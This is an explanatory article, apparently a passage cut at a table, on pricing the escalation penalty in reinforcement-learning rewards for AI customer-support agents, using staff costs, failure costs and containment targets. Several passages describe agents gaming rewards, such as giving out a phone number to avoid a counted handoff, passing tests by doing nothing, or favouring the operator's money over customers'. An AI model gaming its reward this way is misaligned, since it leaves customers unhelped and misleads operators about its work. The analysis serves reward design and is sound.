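# Setting the Escalation Penalty for AI Customer-Support Agents from Contact Costs and Containment Targets

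## The handoff decision and the number that prices it

An AI customer-support agent is a program, built on a large language model, that talks with a company's customers, looks up their records and settles the requests it can. No agent settles every request, so the operator (the company that runs the agent) keeps staff to take over the rest. Passing a customer to staff is called a handoff, or escalation. Some operators train their agents by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more frequent when it earns a higher score. They have to decide how much to deduct from the score for a handoff, an amount called the escalation penalty. The agent passes on customers it could have helped if the penalty is too low, and keeps customers it cannot help if the penalty is too high.

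A contact is a single customer request, from first message to close. For example, a bank customer writes that a shop promised a refund three weeks ago and that nothing has appeared on the card statement. The agent can answer by looking up the account and opening a dispute over the charge, ask which card the refund was due on, since the customer may hold two, or hand the contact over to a person. Live systems have similar options. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for a referral programme that has answering, clarifying and handing over among its possible outcomes at every customer turn.

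### Too soon and too late

Suppose the agent hands over at the first message. A member of staff reads it, opens the same account page and files the same dispute the agent could have filed. The operator has paid for staff time it didn't need, and the customer has waited in a queue. Half-trained agents do this. In *RL-ADA*, Narayanan, Rajgarhia and Mukherji (2026) trained a small banking agent against a simulated customer. The agent had a dispute tool that covered requests such as a missing refund, but an early version sent dispute cases to a human instead of using it. That version picked the right tool in 75% of the 12 test scenarios, and a later version did so in all of them, though these figures are rough because there were so few scenarios.

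Pressure from the customer can have the same effect. In an airline conversation from *XYEval* (2026), a test of how agents respond to bad advice, a passenger demands compensation for a flight that has already landed. The agent checks the policy and correctly declines, but transfers the call when the passenger insists on a supervisor. *XYEval* counts this as a failure because staff can only repeat the refusal. Stoianov and colleagues, however, allow a handoff to earn reward when the customer's latest message asks for a human. An operator has to choose between these positions, because a penalty on handoffs also applies when customers ask for a person, unless the reward exempts those requests.

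An agent that keeps explaining the refund timetable instead of handing off the chat can leave the customer angry. The best evidence on what follows comes from *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which reports a field experiment with 647 customer-service workers on Alibaba's Taobao marketplace. When monitoring software passed a chat to staff because the customer had become frustrated, the chat ran 40.8% longer than a comparable one that staff had handled from the start. Customers were 6 percentage points more likely to return with the same problem within seven days, and ratings were 0.93 points lower on a five-point scale. Chats handed off because the request was beyond the agent's ability ran 19.1% longer, but repeat contacts and ratings showed no statistically detectable change.

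The frustrated handoffs also tended to come later in the chat. Alibaba randomised which workers supervised the agent, not which customers became frustrated, so part of the gap may come from customers who would have been difficult anyway. Even so, the delay probably did some harm.

### Policy, reward and training

A policy is the rule that determines what the agent does next from what it has seen so far. In a language model, this rule is encoded in numerical weights rather than written down, and it gives each possible action a probability. Given the refund message, for example, an agent might answer on 50 tries out of 100, ask a question on 30 and hand over on 20. A reward is the number that the training program assigns to an attempt. Reinforcement learning runs the agent through many recorded or simulated contacts, scores what it does, and adjusts the weights so that higher-scoring attempts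 become more likely. The agent gets no separate instruction about when to hand over, so training doesn't account for anything the reward leaves out.

*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated retail and airline support, uses roughly the obvious measure, which is whether the agent solved the problem. In one retail task, the agent succeeds only if it records the correct return, makes no other change to the shop's database, and includes the two correct amounts in its messages to the customer.

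In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Meituan trained agents on tasks from this benchmark, with a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 for anything else. If a task requires a change to the database, a handoff earns 0, the same as a botched refund. During training, the agents called their "Transfer to Human Agent" tool less and less. The reward could explain this decline, but so could the agents' improvement at the tasks. The largest agent completed 58.9% of the retail tasks before this training and 72.6% after it. The reward is a problem for contacts that an agent cannot solve even after training, because it gives the agent no reason to hand them to a person.

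A reward for outcomes can also give too much credit. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in *τ-bench*. In some tasks the agent should refuse the request, for instance when a ticket is non-refundable, and a correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, just as doing nothing does. A handoff that writes nothing to the database would presumably also earn the full reward on these tasks, even though staff would still have to deliver the refusal.

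Stoianov and colleagues ran into a related problem when they rewarded only the factual accuracy of replies. An agent can avoid unsupported statements by giving short replies, leaving part of the request unanswered or deferring to staff. With this reward, the agent gave a text answer in 77.6% of cases, compared with 81.2% when the reward also credited complete answers. The difference is small, and the cases without a text answer include clarifying questions as well as handoffs. Their final reward keeps the credit for complete answers, and a separate check gives no credit for an unwarranted handoff.

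So every reward implies a penalty for handoffs, even if its designer didn't choose one. Scoring a handoff as a failure gives it the full failure penalty, while scoring it as a success gives it none. A separate term for handoffs lets the operator choose a value in between.

### The three-outcome reward

The simplest reward with an escalation penalty distinguishes three outcomes. A correct action costs nothing, an escalation costs human labour, and a wrong action costs more than that labour would have. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) uses this structure to study when language models defer to people. The reward is the negative of these costs. Let c_w be the failure cost, the expected loss when the agent keeps a contact and does not solve it, and let k be the escalation penalty. The dollar figures are illustrative.

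| How the contact ends | Reward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent solves it | 0 | $0 |
| The agent keeps it and fails | −c_w | −$40 |
| The agent hands it over | −k | −$12 |

Only the differences between rows affect how the agent ranks its options. Adding $5 to every row would not change the ranking, so a solved contact can be set to zero. A clarifying question has no row because it does not end the contact. It is worth asking if it raises the chance of ending in the first row.

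If the agent has a probability p of solving the refund problem, keeping the contact has an expected reward of −(1 − p) × c_w, and handing it over has a reward of −k. If k is zero, handing over is better unless the agent is certain to succeed, in which case the two rewards are equal. An agent that learned this perfectly would hand over nearly every contact and save the operator almost no work.

At the other extreme, if k is $50, the agent never hands over a contact, whatever the customer writes. Even when it has no chance of resolving the contact, it loses only $40 by keeping it, which is less than it would lose by handing it over.

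With a $12 escalation penalty, whether the agent should keep the refund contact depends on its chance of success. At a 90% chance, keeping the contact costs $4 on average, so the agent should keep it. At 50%, keeping it costs $20 on average, so the agent should hand it over. The break-even threshold lies between these two probabilities and depends only on the ratio of the penalty to the failure cost.

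Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method in all three of the training projects above, moves the agent towards this choice by having it attempt the same contact several times and scoring each attempt against the group's average. Suppose four of eight attempts at the refund contact succeed, two fail and two end in a handoff. The average reward is −$13. A handoff, at −$12, is slightly above the average, so training makes handoffs on such contacts slightly more likely. If the penalty rises to $20 while the customer and the bank stay the same, the average drops to −$15. A handoff is then below the average, so training discourages it.

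This reward is crude in at least two ways. It applies the same penalty to a handoff whether or not staff go on to solve the problem, and whether it happens at the first message or the twentieth. The Taobao results suggest that early and late handoffs are different events.

### Containment is not resolution

Operators usually follow these choices through two rates. The containment rate is the share of contacts that end without a handoff, whether or not anyone solved the problem. The resolution rate is the share in which someone did. Here is a made-up count of 100 contacts:

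| | Solved | Not solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent kept the contact | 55 | 15 | 70 |
| Agent handed it over | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

Containment is 70% and resolution is 82% across the hundred contacts. Suppose the operator retrains the agent to hand off less often, and it keeps ten more contacts. The agent solves three of those ten, whereas staff would have solved nine. Containment rises to 80%, but resolution falls to 76%. At the example's prices, the total cost rises from $960 to $1,120.

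The 15 unsolved contacts in the top row are easy to overlook. Calabrio's *Demystifying chatbot containment rates with analytics* lists ways they arise: the customer gives up, gets stuck in a loop with the bot before looking elsewhere, or finishes the chat and then phones. Calabrio sells software for measuring such things, but companies that sell support agents also concede that contained contacts can go unsolved. Atlassian recommends measuring resolution instead, while granting that containment is economically useful. The definition of containment is also open to dispute.

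The two rates can rise together. When Stoianov and colleagues replaced an older scripted bot with their trained agent, the share of conversations that closed without staff rose from 63.3% to 80.8%. That increase alone could have come from stonewalling customers, but repeat contact within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%, so it probably did not.

Neither rate measures whether the agent chose well. Over-escalation means handing over contacts the agent should have kept, and under-escalation means keeping contacts it should have handed over. *SCOPE* (2026), a method for turning written policies into checking programs, tests separately whether the conversation warranted a handoff and whether the agent's last reply made one. The agent passes if the two results match. The second test counts opening a ticket for a human specialist as a handoff, but not giving the customer a phone number. An agent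 penalized for transfers could therefore learn to give out the number instead.

Whether the agent should have escalated a contact depends on its chance of solving it at the time, which the outcome alone doesn't reveal. An agent that keeps ten contacts, each with a 90% chance of being solved, will fail on about one. That failure costs $40, while handing off all ten would have cost $120, so it is bad luck rather than under-escalation. The table above can't show how many of the 15 unsolved contacts the agent was right to keep.

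In *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Airbnb had to judge this from live traffic. Their redesigned assistant makes escalation an explicit choice, whereas its predecessor could simply write that a person would help. In a test with about 2,700 users, replies offering to connect the customer to a human fell from 9.56% to 2.49%, but the actual handoff rate fell only from 8.56% to 8.20%. They take the steady handoff rate as evidence against under-escalation. This evidence is fair but indirect, because the rate could also stay steady if some needed handoffs disappeared and needless ones replaced them.

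### What goes into the penalty

Designers often set the escalation penalty by feel. Narayanan and colleagues list escalation cost among the settings that each deployment can tune, and say they chose their reward values pragmatically, based on how stable early training looked. Letting the model decide when to escalate is no safer. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models prediction tasks, such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations, with a stated accuracy for each prediction, and estimated the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family, so an operator that swapped one for the other would unintentionally change its handoff policy.

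An operator can do better by building the penalty from four inputs. The staff cost of a handoff (c_h) is the extra staff spending caused by one more handoff, $12 in the example. The failure cost, $40, sets the scale because a penalty is meaningful only relative to it. The state of the queue matters because a handoff makes other customers wait at a busy hour but may delay nobody at a quiet one. Each of these three inputs corresponds to money or time that somebody loses, though the amount may be hard to measure.

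The fourth input is the containment target, a containment rate that management or a contract requires. A target of 80% does not by itself make a handoff more expensive to staff, but it can still push the penalty above $12, because raising the penalty is a direct way to get more containment from the same agent. In the count of 100 contacts, the ten extra points of containment cost the operator $160.

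## What one handoff costs in staff time

The $12 staff cost in the example is the price of 24 minutes of a person's paid time. Each member of staff costs the operator $30 an hour and needs 18 minutes to deal with a contact that the agent has handed over. Staff spend 75% of their paid time on contacts, and this share is their occupancy. With w for the hourly cost, m for the minutes of work and u for occupancy, the calculation is:

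c_h = w × (m ÷ 60) ÷ u = $30 × 0.3 ÷ 0.75 = $12

Dividing by occupancy, which is easy to forget, accounts for the paid time that comes with the work. At 75% occupancy, every 18 minutes of work comes with 6 minutes in which the person waits for a customer, does paperwork or attends training, so the operator pays for 24 minutes.

### The hourly cost

The median customer service representative in the United States earned $21.53 an hour in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives*, a page in the US government's guide to occupations. That figure is too low for w because employers also pay for insurance, leave, pensions and payroll taxes. A wage that includes these is called a loaded wage. The bureau's *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) shows that private employers spent $36.42 an hour on office and administrative workers, including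 customer service, in March 2026, of which $25.00 was wages. Applying the same ratio to $21.53 gives a loaded wage of about $31, close to the example's $30.

The figure varies between operators. The median wage was $17.68 in business support services, the industry that includes outsourced call centers, and $23.41 in wholesale trade. Loaded at the same ratio, these wages come to about $26 and $34 an hour, which would put the cost of a handoff at $10.30 and $13.60. Part-time staff cost less because benefits make up a smaller share of their compensation. Across all private employers in June 2026, benefits were 31.5% of the cost of a full-time worker but 20.0% for a part-time one, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation Summary* (2026).

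These are costs per hour worked, so they already include the cost of holidays and sick leave. An operator that also counts holidays as idle time when it measures occupancy will count their cost twice.

### The minutes of work

The example's 18 minutes consist of 3 minutes reading what the customer and the agent have written, 12 minutes helping the customer, and 3 minutes of wrap-up (writing notes and closing the case). That is about twice as long as staff spend on an average service call. In ContactBabel's *The 2025 US Contact Center Decision-Makers' Guide* (2025), an industry survey, the average service call lasted 423 seconds in 2024. Staff spent 49.6% of their time talking and 13.7% on wrap-up, or about 17 seconds of wrap-up for each minute of talk, which brings the total to roughly nine minutes per call.

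The survey can also be used to check the occupancy figure. Staff spent 71% of their time on talking, wrap-up, email and chat, were idle for 12%, and spent the rest on administration, training and other activities. At 71% occupancy, the handoff in the example would cost $12.70. Many planners, however, define occupancy more narrowly, as contact time divided by contact time plus idle time, which makes the same staff 85% occupied. Using 85% gives about $10.60, which is too low because it leaves out the hours spent on training and administration.

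Staff time needs more careful measurement for chat than for phone calls because one worker can serve several customers at once. In the Taobao experiment, Wang and colleagues recorded an average chat length of 462 seconds, but the worker was active in that chat for only 248 seconds. Using the full length would nearly double the estimate of the work. Dividing it by three, the approximate number of chats each worker had open at a time, gives around 150 seconds and misses much of the work. It's better to take m from activity logs if the operator has them.

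### Why a handed-over contact takes longer

An agent that works well handles the easy contacts and leaves the harder ones to staff. In the count of 100 contacts above, the agent kept 70 and handed over 30. Suppose that staff, starting from scratch, would have taken about 4 minutes on each of the 70 and 21 minutes on each of the 30. The average over all 100 is about nine minutes, in line with the survey, but the contacts that reach staff are the 21-minute ones. An operator that used its old average handling time would underestimate the staff cost of a handoff by about half.

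In the survey data, the average service call grew from 306 seconds in 2012 to 423 in 2024. Customers could do more for themselves online over that period, so part of the increase may have come from easy calls moving elsewhere. Other changes over those years could also have contributed.

A takeover also adds work for staff, though less than the length of the chat suggests. Taobao chats that staff took over ran longer than comparable chats that staff handled throughout. They were 9.5% longer when the worker chose to step in, 19.1% longer when the reason was a technical problem, and 40.8% longer when it was a frustrated customer. These durations include the AI agent's part of the chat. After a takeover for a technical problem, staff handled 65% of the exchanges on average. After one for frustration, they handled only 43% and sent fewer messages, 8.9 against 10.0.

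The frustrated customers had the longest chats, but they did not take more staff effort after the takeover. An operator that raised c_h by 40.8% for them would be counting the AI agent's time as staff time. The harm in those chats was the repeat contacts and low ratings, which belong in the failure cost.

The agent's work before the handoff didn't save staff much either. Staff still went through 5.1 to 5.5 exchanges after taking over, compared with 7.2 in the average chat across the whole experiment. The comparison is rough, because most chats in that average were of a kind the agent wasn't allowed to handle.

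### Handing over the conversation as well as the customer

Staff have less to redo when they receive the background along with the customer, which the industry calls a warm transfer. In a cold transfer, the customer just joins another queue. In the example, staff spend 3 minutes reading the conversation if they receive it. Without it, they might spend 6 minutes asking the customer for the same information again, which would raise the total time from 18 minutes to 21 and the cost of the handoff from $12 to $14.

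Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2025), in *Customer Service Operations*, build this difference into a mathematical model of a front-line worker who can keep trying to solve a problem or pass it to an expert. A cold transfer costs the company more for the expert's time, because the expert has to start with less. A warm transfer costs more of the front-line worker's time, because that worker has to wait for an expert and explain the case. In simplified form, a cold transfer is better when

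value of the front-line worker's time × extra time a warm transfer takes ≥ c_cold − c_warm,

where the right-hand side is the extra cost of the expert's time. A busy front-line worker may therefore be right to drop the customer into the next queue and turn to somebody else.

For an AI agent the left-hand side is close to zero, since it can write a summary while serving other customers, so sending the background is worthwhile whenever it saves staff any time. Current products can pass on background, although Dada and colleagues' model assumes that chatbots can make only cold transfers. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes three of these products. Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce pass on the conversation history, and Intercom's Fin can be followed by an AI-written summary. None of the three descriptions establishes that the person receiving the material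 understands it, so an operator should time its staff before assuming a saving.

The best measurement of how much time good notes save comes from transfers between people. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested software at Airbnb that writes short notes during a case. They compared sites that adopted it with sites that kept end-of-case summaries, from three months before the change to one month after. Working time fell by 3% overall and by up to 9% in complex cases involving at least three staff members. The share of time staff spent writing notes by hand fell from 10% to 3%.

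On an 18-minute handoff, savings of 3% and 9% would be worth about $0.36 and $1.08. Having notes at all could save more, because the comparison sites already had summaries. Gartner (2022), a research and advisory firm, estimated that software that collects the customer's name, policy number and reason for calling could remove up to a third of the time staff spend on an interaction, which would reduce the example from $12 to $8. That figure is an analyst's upper limit, not a measured result, so an operator should test it before using it in the formula.

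### Why the published cost per contact is the wrong number

Operators without their own figures may use a published cost per contact, but the figures in the best-known recent benchmark are almost three years old. Gartner's *Benchmarks to Assess Your Customer Service Costs* (Moncus, 2024) reported medians of $13.50 for contacts that involve staff and $1.84 for self-service. ContactBabel's *The 2026 US Contact Center Decision-Makers' Guide* (2026), based on a survey of 207 US organizations, puts the average cost of an inbound call at $7.20. The guide's percentages imply about $5.85 for a web chat and $4.90 for an email.

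The surveys probably differ because they cover different kinds of company or count different costs, since customer service did not become half as expensive in two years. At $31 an hour and 71% occupancy, nine minutes of work costs about $6.60. This rough calculation suggests that ContactBabel's figure is mostly labor, with only 60 cents left for everything else. Gartner's $13.50 would have to cover much longer contacts or much more overhead. Its closeness to the example's $12 is a coincidence and is not evidence that either figure is right for a particular operator.

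The penalty should be based on marginal cost, which is what one more handoff adds. Even an accurate average cost is unsuitable because it divides all spending by the number of contacts, including spending that one more handoff doesn't change. Suppose an operator has 100,000 handoffs a year and spends $1.2 million on staff time and another $600,000 on offices, software and management. Its average cost is $18 per handoff. If the agent then handles 10,000 more contacts without a handoff, the operator saves about $120,000 in staff time, but the other $600,000 stays the same. An $18 penalty would overstate the savings by about $60,000.

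Some overhead grows with the number of staff. For example, Intercom's helpdesk software starts at $29 a month per seat. A person who works 160 hours a month, at 24 paid minutes per handoff, handles 400 handoffs, so the software adds about 7 cents to each one. Supervisors cost more than software, and an operator that hires one for every fifteen staff should include a share of that salary, but the office lease is usually left out.

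### When the marginal cost is not $12

The marginal cost also depends on how the operator employs its staff. The $15 fee in the table is made up.

| Staffing arrangement | What one more handoff adds | Cost in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Salaried staff with idle time | Almost no extra spending | About $0 |
| Staffing that follows the number of handoffs | 24 paid minutes | $12 |
| Overtime | 24 paid minutes at a higher rate | About $13.60 |
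| Outsourcer that bills per contact | The fee | $15 |

An operator pays idle salaried staff the same wages whether or not the agent hands over a contact. Dada and colleagues therefore call their front-line worker's wage "sunk" and leave it out of each decision. But this reasoning holds only while the schedule is fixed. If the agent hands over an extra 500 contacts every week, the operator will eventually hire someone to handle them. A trained policy usually stays in place for weeks or months, long enough for the schedule to change, so $12 is a better starting point than zero. This figure excludes the charge for making other customers wait longer at busy times.

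Overtime raises the hourly cost by less than half because time and a half applies only to the wage, which is about $20.60 of the example's $30. An extra hour also adds payroll taxes, but no health insurance or leave. On the Bureau's figures, an overtime hour costs about $34, not $45. If the overtime falls in a rush, when staff are 90% occupied, the higher occupancy offsets this increase, and the staff cost of a handoff is about $11.35.

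When an outsourcer handles the handoffs, the operator pays a fee, and the staff minutes no longer affect its costs directly. The fee has to cover the outsourcer's offices, managers and profit, so costs that would be fixed in-house become marginal. A charge between two departments of the same company doesn't change the company's marginal cost. If the staff department bills the AI team $18 for each handoff, the company still spends only $12 more.

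Under Taobao's contract with its workers, a handoff added work for the person without directly adding to Alibaba's wage bill. The workers were paid by the chat, and for chats in the agent's category they earned the same amount whether the agent finished the job under their supervision or they did it themselves. A penalty based only on the wage bill would be near zero, and the agent would learn to hand off chats without regard for the workers' time. Alibaba might still pay for the extra work later, if workers left or asked for a higher rate.

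### Subtracting what the agent would have cost

A handoff can also save money, because the AI agent stops working on the contact. The penalty should include the staff cost minus the running cost that the handoff avoids. It should leave out anything the operator pays for either way, including building the agent, the messages it has already written, and the wages of people who monitor it.

The amount left to subtract depends on the contract. Intercom's *Get the #1 AI Agent*, the price page for Fin, lists $0.99 per outcome, and an outcome includes any conversation where the customer asks for no more help after Fin's last answer. Intercom charges nothing when Fin simply passes a conversation to staff. If the example's operator bought its agent on these terms, a solved contact would cost $0.99 and a handoff $12, so the handoff would add $11.01. Intercom does charge $0.99 when Fin completes a procedure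 that the operator has set up to end in a handoff. Both options then include the fee, so the difference is $12 again.

Under older contracts, a handoff often saved no chatbot fees that could be subtracted from its staff cost. BlackBeltHelp, a company that runs customer service for colleges, told Dada and colleagues in 2022 that its clients paid engineers to train a chatbot but did not pay for each request it resolved. An operator that runs its own language model today pays for each further message, so a handoff at the start of a long conversation saves more than one near the end.

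At current prices the correction is small enough that the example can stay at $12, but it may grow. Gartner (2026) predicts that generative AI will cost more than $3 per resolution by 2030, as data centers become more expensive, sellers stop subsidizing their prices and agents take on harder requests. A $3 running cost would reduce the net cost of the example's handoff to $9. Gartner also expects $3 to be more than many offshore staff cost. If offshore staff could handle a contact for $2.50, handing it over at the first message would save 50 cents, and on these two costs alone the agent should receive a small bonus for doing so. The example's operator is still some way from that point, because its staff cost twelve times Fin's present price.

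## What it costs when the agent keeps a contact it cannot solve

When the agent keeps a contact, the operator avoids the $12 that a handoff costs in staff time. If the agent then fails, the operator loses $40 on average. Some customers come back, some take their business elsewhere, and some have received a wrong answer or payment that the operator has to put right. The failure cost, c_w, adds up these losses, each multiplied by its probability:

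c_w = (60% × $15) + (2% × $1,000) + (5% × $220) = $9 + $20 + $11 = $40

| Part of the failure cost | Cost per failed contact | How the operator can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat contacts | $9 | Measure it in contact logs |
| Lost customers | $20 | Estimate it from retention records |
| Errors and complaints | $11 | Measure credits and staff time, estimate legal risk |
| The customer's own time | Not included | Estimate it, if the operator chooses to count it |

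The percentages are shares of all failed contacts, and they can overlap. If one customer returns, complains and then closes the account, all three losses count. Each percentage should be the increase over the rate after solved contacts, because a solved contact has a reward of zero.

### Repeat contacts

Some customers come back even after good service. In the Taobao experiment, Wang and colleagues found that 43% of all chats led to another contact about the same problem within seven days, and staff had handled most of those chats without an AI agent. If the example's operator finds that 70% of customers return after a failure and 10% after a success, the difference is the 60% in the formula. Using the raw 70% would overstate c_w by $1.50.

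A returning customer costs $15 rather than $12 because staff need 22.5 minutes instead of 18. They have to find out what the agent told the customer, and sometimes undo it. Staff don't solve every repeat contact either. If they fail on a tenth of them and 60% of those customers return again, the $9 becomes about $9.60.

The cost of repeat contacts is the easiest part of c_w to measure, but the logs can miss some of them. A customer who gives up on the chat and phones will appear as a new contact unless the operator links the chat and the call by account number. If the agent wrongly tells a customer to wait ten days for a refund, a count of repeat contacts within seven days will record the chat as a success.

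### Lost customers

Half of the $40 comes from the two customers in a hundred who leave. The $1,000 is what the bank would have earned from each of them in the future, after its own costs. This is the least certain part of the calculation. If 1% leave, c_w is $30, and if 4% leave, it is $60. The loss doesn't appear in any support department's budget, so it is easy to leave out.

The closest research is on complaints. Knox and van Oest (2014), in *Customer complaints and recovery effectiveness*, followed 20,000 new customers of an internet and catalog retailer for two and a half years. Customers who complained were substantially more likely to stop buying. Fixing the problem afterwards reduced that effect but almost never removed it. If the same holds for AI support agents, a customer whose problem staff solve after a failed chat is still more likely to leave than one whom the agent helped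 the first time.

The loss also depends on whether the customer is new or established. In *Complaint Management*, a summary for the BI Norwegian Business School, the same researchers explain that new customers are more likely to leave after a complaint, but that the company loses more future purchases when an established customer leaves. In a made-up example, a new customer with a 4% chance of leaving and a value of $300 represents an expected loss of $12, while an established customer with a 1.5% chance and a value of $2,000 represents an expected loss of $30. For a new customer, a second failure is likely to end the relationship whether or not the company fixes it. An operator therefore has good reason to use a higher c_w when the customer's previous contact also failed.

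None of this confirms the 2%. The data are more than a decade old and come from retail customers who had complained, whereas many customers say nothing when an agent fails them. An operator can compare how many customers leave after failed and solved contacts, but by a standard calculation, telling a 12% departure rate from a 10% one takes about 3,800 customers in each group. Customers with unsolved problems may also have had worse problems to begin with. A fairer test is to hand over a random sample of the contacts that the agent would have kept and see whether those customers stay longer.

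A customer can also stay with the company but avoid its agent. Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March, and only 27% were willing to use a chatbot again after it had failed them. If a failure makes half of customers insist on staff the next time, and the agent would have solved 55% of those later contacts, each failed contact costs the operator an average of $3.30 in unnecessary $12 handoffs.

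The example leaves this $3.30 out because survey answers are a poor guide to what people do. In the same survey, 49% said they would have been willing to use a chatbot if the company had offered one, but only 7% had used a chatbot or digital assistant in their most recent service contact. An operator can replace the guess with a figure from its own records by checking how often customers ask for a person after a failed chat.

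### Wrong answers, complaints and legal liability

An agent that can't solve a problem may still give an answer. In the example, 5% of failed contacts lead to an error or a complaint that costs $220 on average. Most of these costs are small. In a group of five, four might cost $75 each, for a duplicated credit or the staff time spent on a complaint, and the fifth might cost $800.

The bank can add up the credits and staff hours only for errors that somebody notices. If the agent pays a refund twice, the bank loses money immediately, but if it wrongly refuses a refund, the customer loses the money and the bank loses nothing unless the customer returns, complains or leaves. An agent trained only on the bank's losses may therefore learn to be more careful with the bank's money than with the customer's.

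*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows how a chatbot's wrong answer can cost a company money. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares in November 2022, after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt spent C$1,630.36 on two flights and applied for the discount, which Air Canada refused.

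The airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal rejected this. It held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a chatbot or an ordinary page, and that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

That sum excludes the staff time spent on the case and on the months of emails before it. The chat would also have looked like a success when it ended, since the customer had an answer and went on to book. An operator that counts only visible failures will miss failures like this one, so it needs to check the accuracy of a sample of the contacts it counted as solved.

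In *Liability for AI*, Eckert (2026) describes a later judgment, of May 12, 2026, in which the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany ordered a cosmetic surgery clinic to stop its chatbot from giving two doctors specialist titles they did not hold. The ruling is not yet final. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) treats it, together with the Canadian case, as an early sign that courts will hold companies effectively strictly liable for their chatbots' statements, meaning liable even if they were not careless. DLA Piper had found no similar decision in the United States. However, a 2025 California law already bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute whether the system caused the harm at all.

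Large companies will soon risk fines in California for failing to transfer a customer who asks for a person. The law, AB 1609, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) shows that the law applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. During business hours, they must make a good-faith effort to connect the customer with a person within 15 minutes of the request, or book an appointment. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

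Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so the chance of a legal penalty for any one chat is probably small. Even so, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10,000 penalty would add $10 to the expected cost of ignoring a request for a person. The agent should not weigh that $10 against the cost of a handoff, because the company has a duty to try to meet the request either way. Exempting requested handoffs from the escalation penalty is simpler. It also fits what customers want, since 87% of those in Gartner's survey called access to a person essential when a company uses generative AI in customer service.

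### The customer's own time

A failed chat also takes up the customer's time, which was one argument for the California law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), an analysis written before the bill passed, contrasts the money companies save with the time customers waste on problems a person could settle in five minutes.

If the bank customer loses half an hour and values their time at $20 an hour, the failure costs that customer $10. This cost does not appear in the bank's accounts, so the example leaves it out. A bank that counts it in full would raise c_w from $40 to $50, which would be a decision about how much weight to give customers' interests. A bank that only wants to account for customers who leave because of the delay does not need to raise c_w, because the $20 for lost customers already covers them.

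Counting only the minutes customers lose after a failed chat will understate the burden on them, because explaining a problem twice seems to bother people more than waiting does. In a survey by Dada and colleagues, customers preferred a warm transfer to a cold one, even when it meant a longer wait.

### A delivery query and a blocked card

The $40 is an average over very different requests. Suppose one customer asks the bank when a new card will arrive, while another is at a supermarket checkout with a card that the bank has blocked. If the agent fails, the first customer can wait another day, but the second can't pay for the shopping, will almost certainly contact the bank again, and may start using another bank's card. The table uses made-up numbers for both.

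| | Card delivery query | Blocked card |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat contacts | 40% × $15 = $6 | 80% × $15 = $12 |
| Lost customers | 0.2% × $1,000 = $2 | 5% × $1,000 = $50 |
| Errors and complaints | 2% × $100 = $2 | 10% × $280 = $28 |
| Failure cost | $10 | $90 |

If the bank's failed contacts consisted of five delivery queries for every three blocked cards, the average c_w would be $40, which is wrong for both. When the agent has an 80% chance of resolving a blocked card, the expected cost of keeping the contact is 20% of $90, or $18, so the agent should spend $12 on a handoff. Using the average lowers that estimate to $8, and the agent keeps the contact. For a delivery query with a 50% chance of success, the average raises the estimate from $5 to $20, so the agent pays for a handoff that isn't worth it.

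On these numbers, failing to resolve a delivery query costs less ($10) than handing it over ($12), even when the agent has no chance of answering it. But the operator may not be allowed to keep the contact. Customer Experience Dive reports that California requires food-delivery platforms to let customers promptly reach a person when automation can't deal with their problem. An operator under a requirement like this needs a rule for handing over such contacts as well as an escalation penalty.

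A separate c_w for every kind of request would be hard to estimate because serious errors are rare. Three or four groups of requests, sorted by how much harm a failure does, would probably capture most of the variation in c_w.

### What happened on Taobao

The agent often tries to solve a contact for a while before handing it to staff, a case not considered so far. The Taobao experiment is the best evidence on what that costs. From August 15 to 31, 2024, Alibaba had 302 randomly chosen workers supervise an AI agent on standardized requests while handling their other chats themselves. Another 345 workers handled all their chats without the agent. Wang and colleagues, who published the results in May 2026, compared how each group's outcomes changed from the two weeks before. The data cover 680,676 chats, but only 5.8% were standardized requests that the agent could take.

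On those requests, chats became 16.8% shorter and ratings fell by 0.41 points on the five-point scale. Repeat contacts within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. But when the researchers analysed the data by hour instead of by day, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant, so the agent may have caused some extra repeat contacts.

The workers' other chats became 1.8% shorter and their ratings rose by 0.09 points, apparently because workers who had help with the simple requests switched away from the harder ones less often. Across all chats, duration fell by 3.2%, with no clear change in ratings or repeat contacts.

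These averages combine chats that ended in very different ways. The researchers therefore matched each of 11,069 chats that began with the agent to a similar chat that a person handled throughout. They matched on the type of request, the tone of the customer's first message and the worker's past performance, among other things. The table separates handoffs that monitoring software triggered from those that workers chose.

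| How the agent's chat ended | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |
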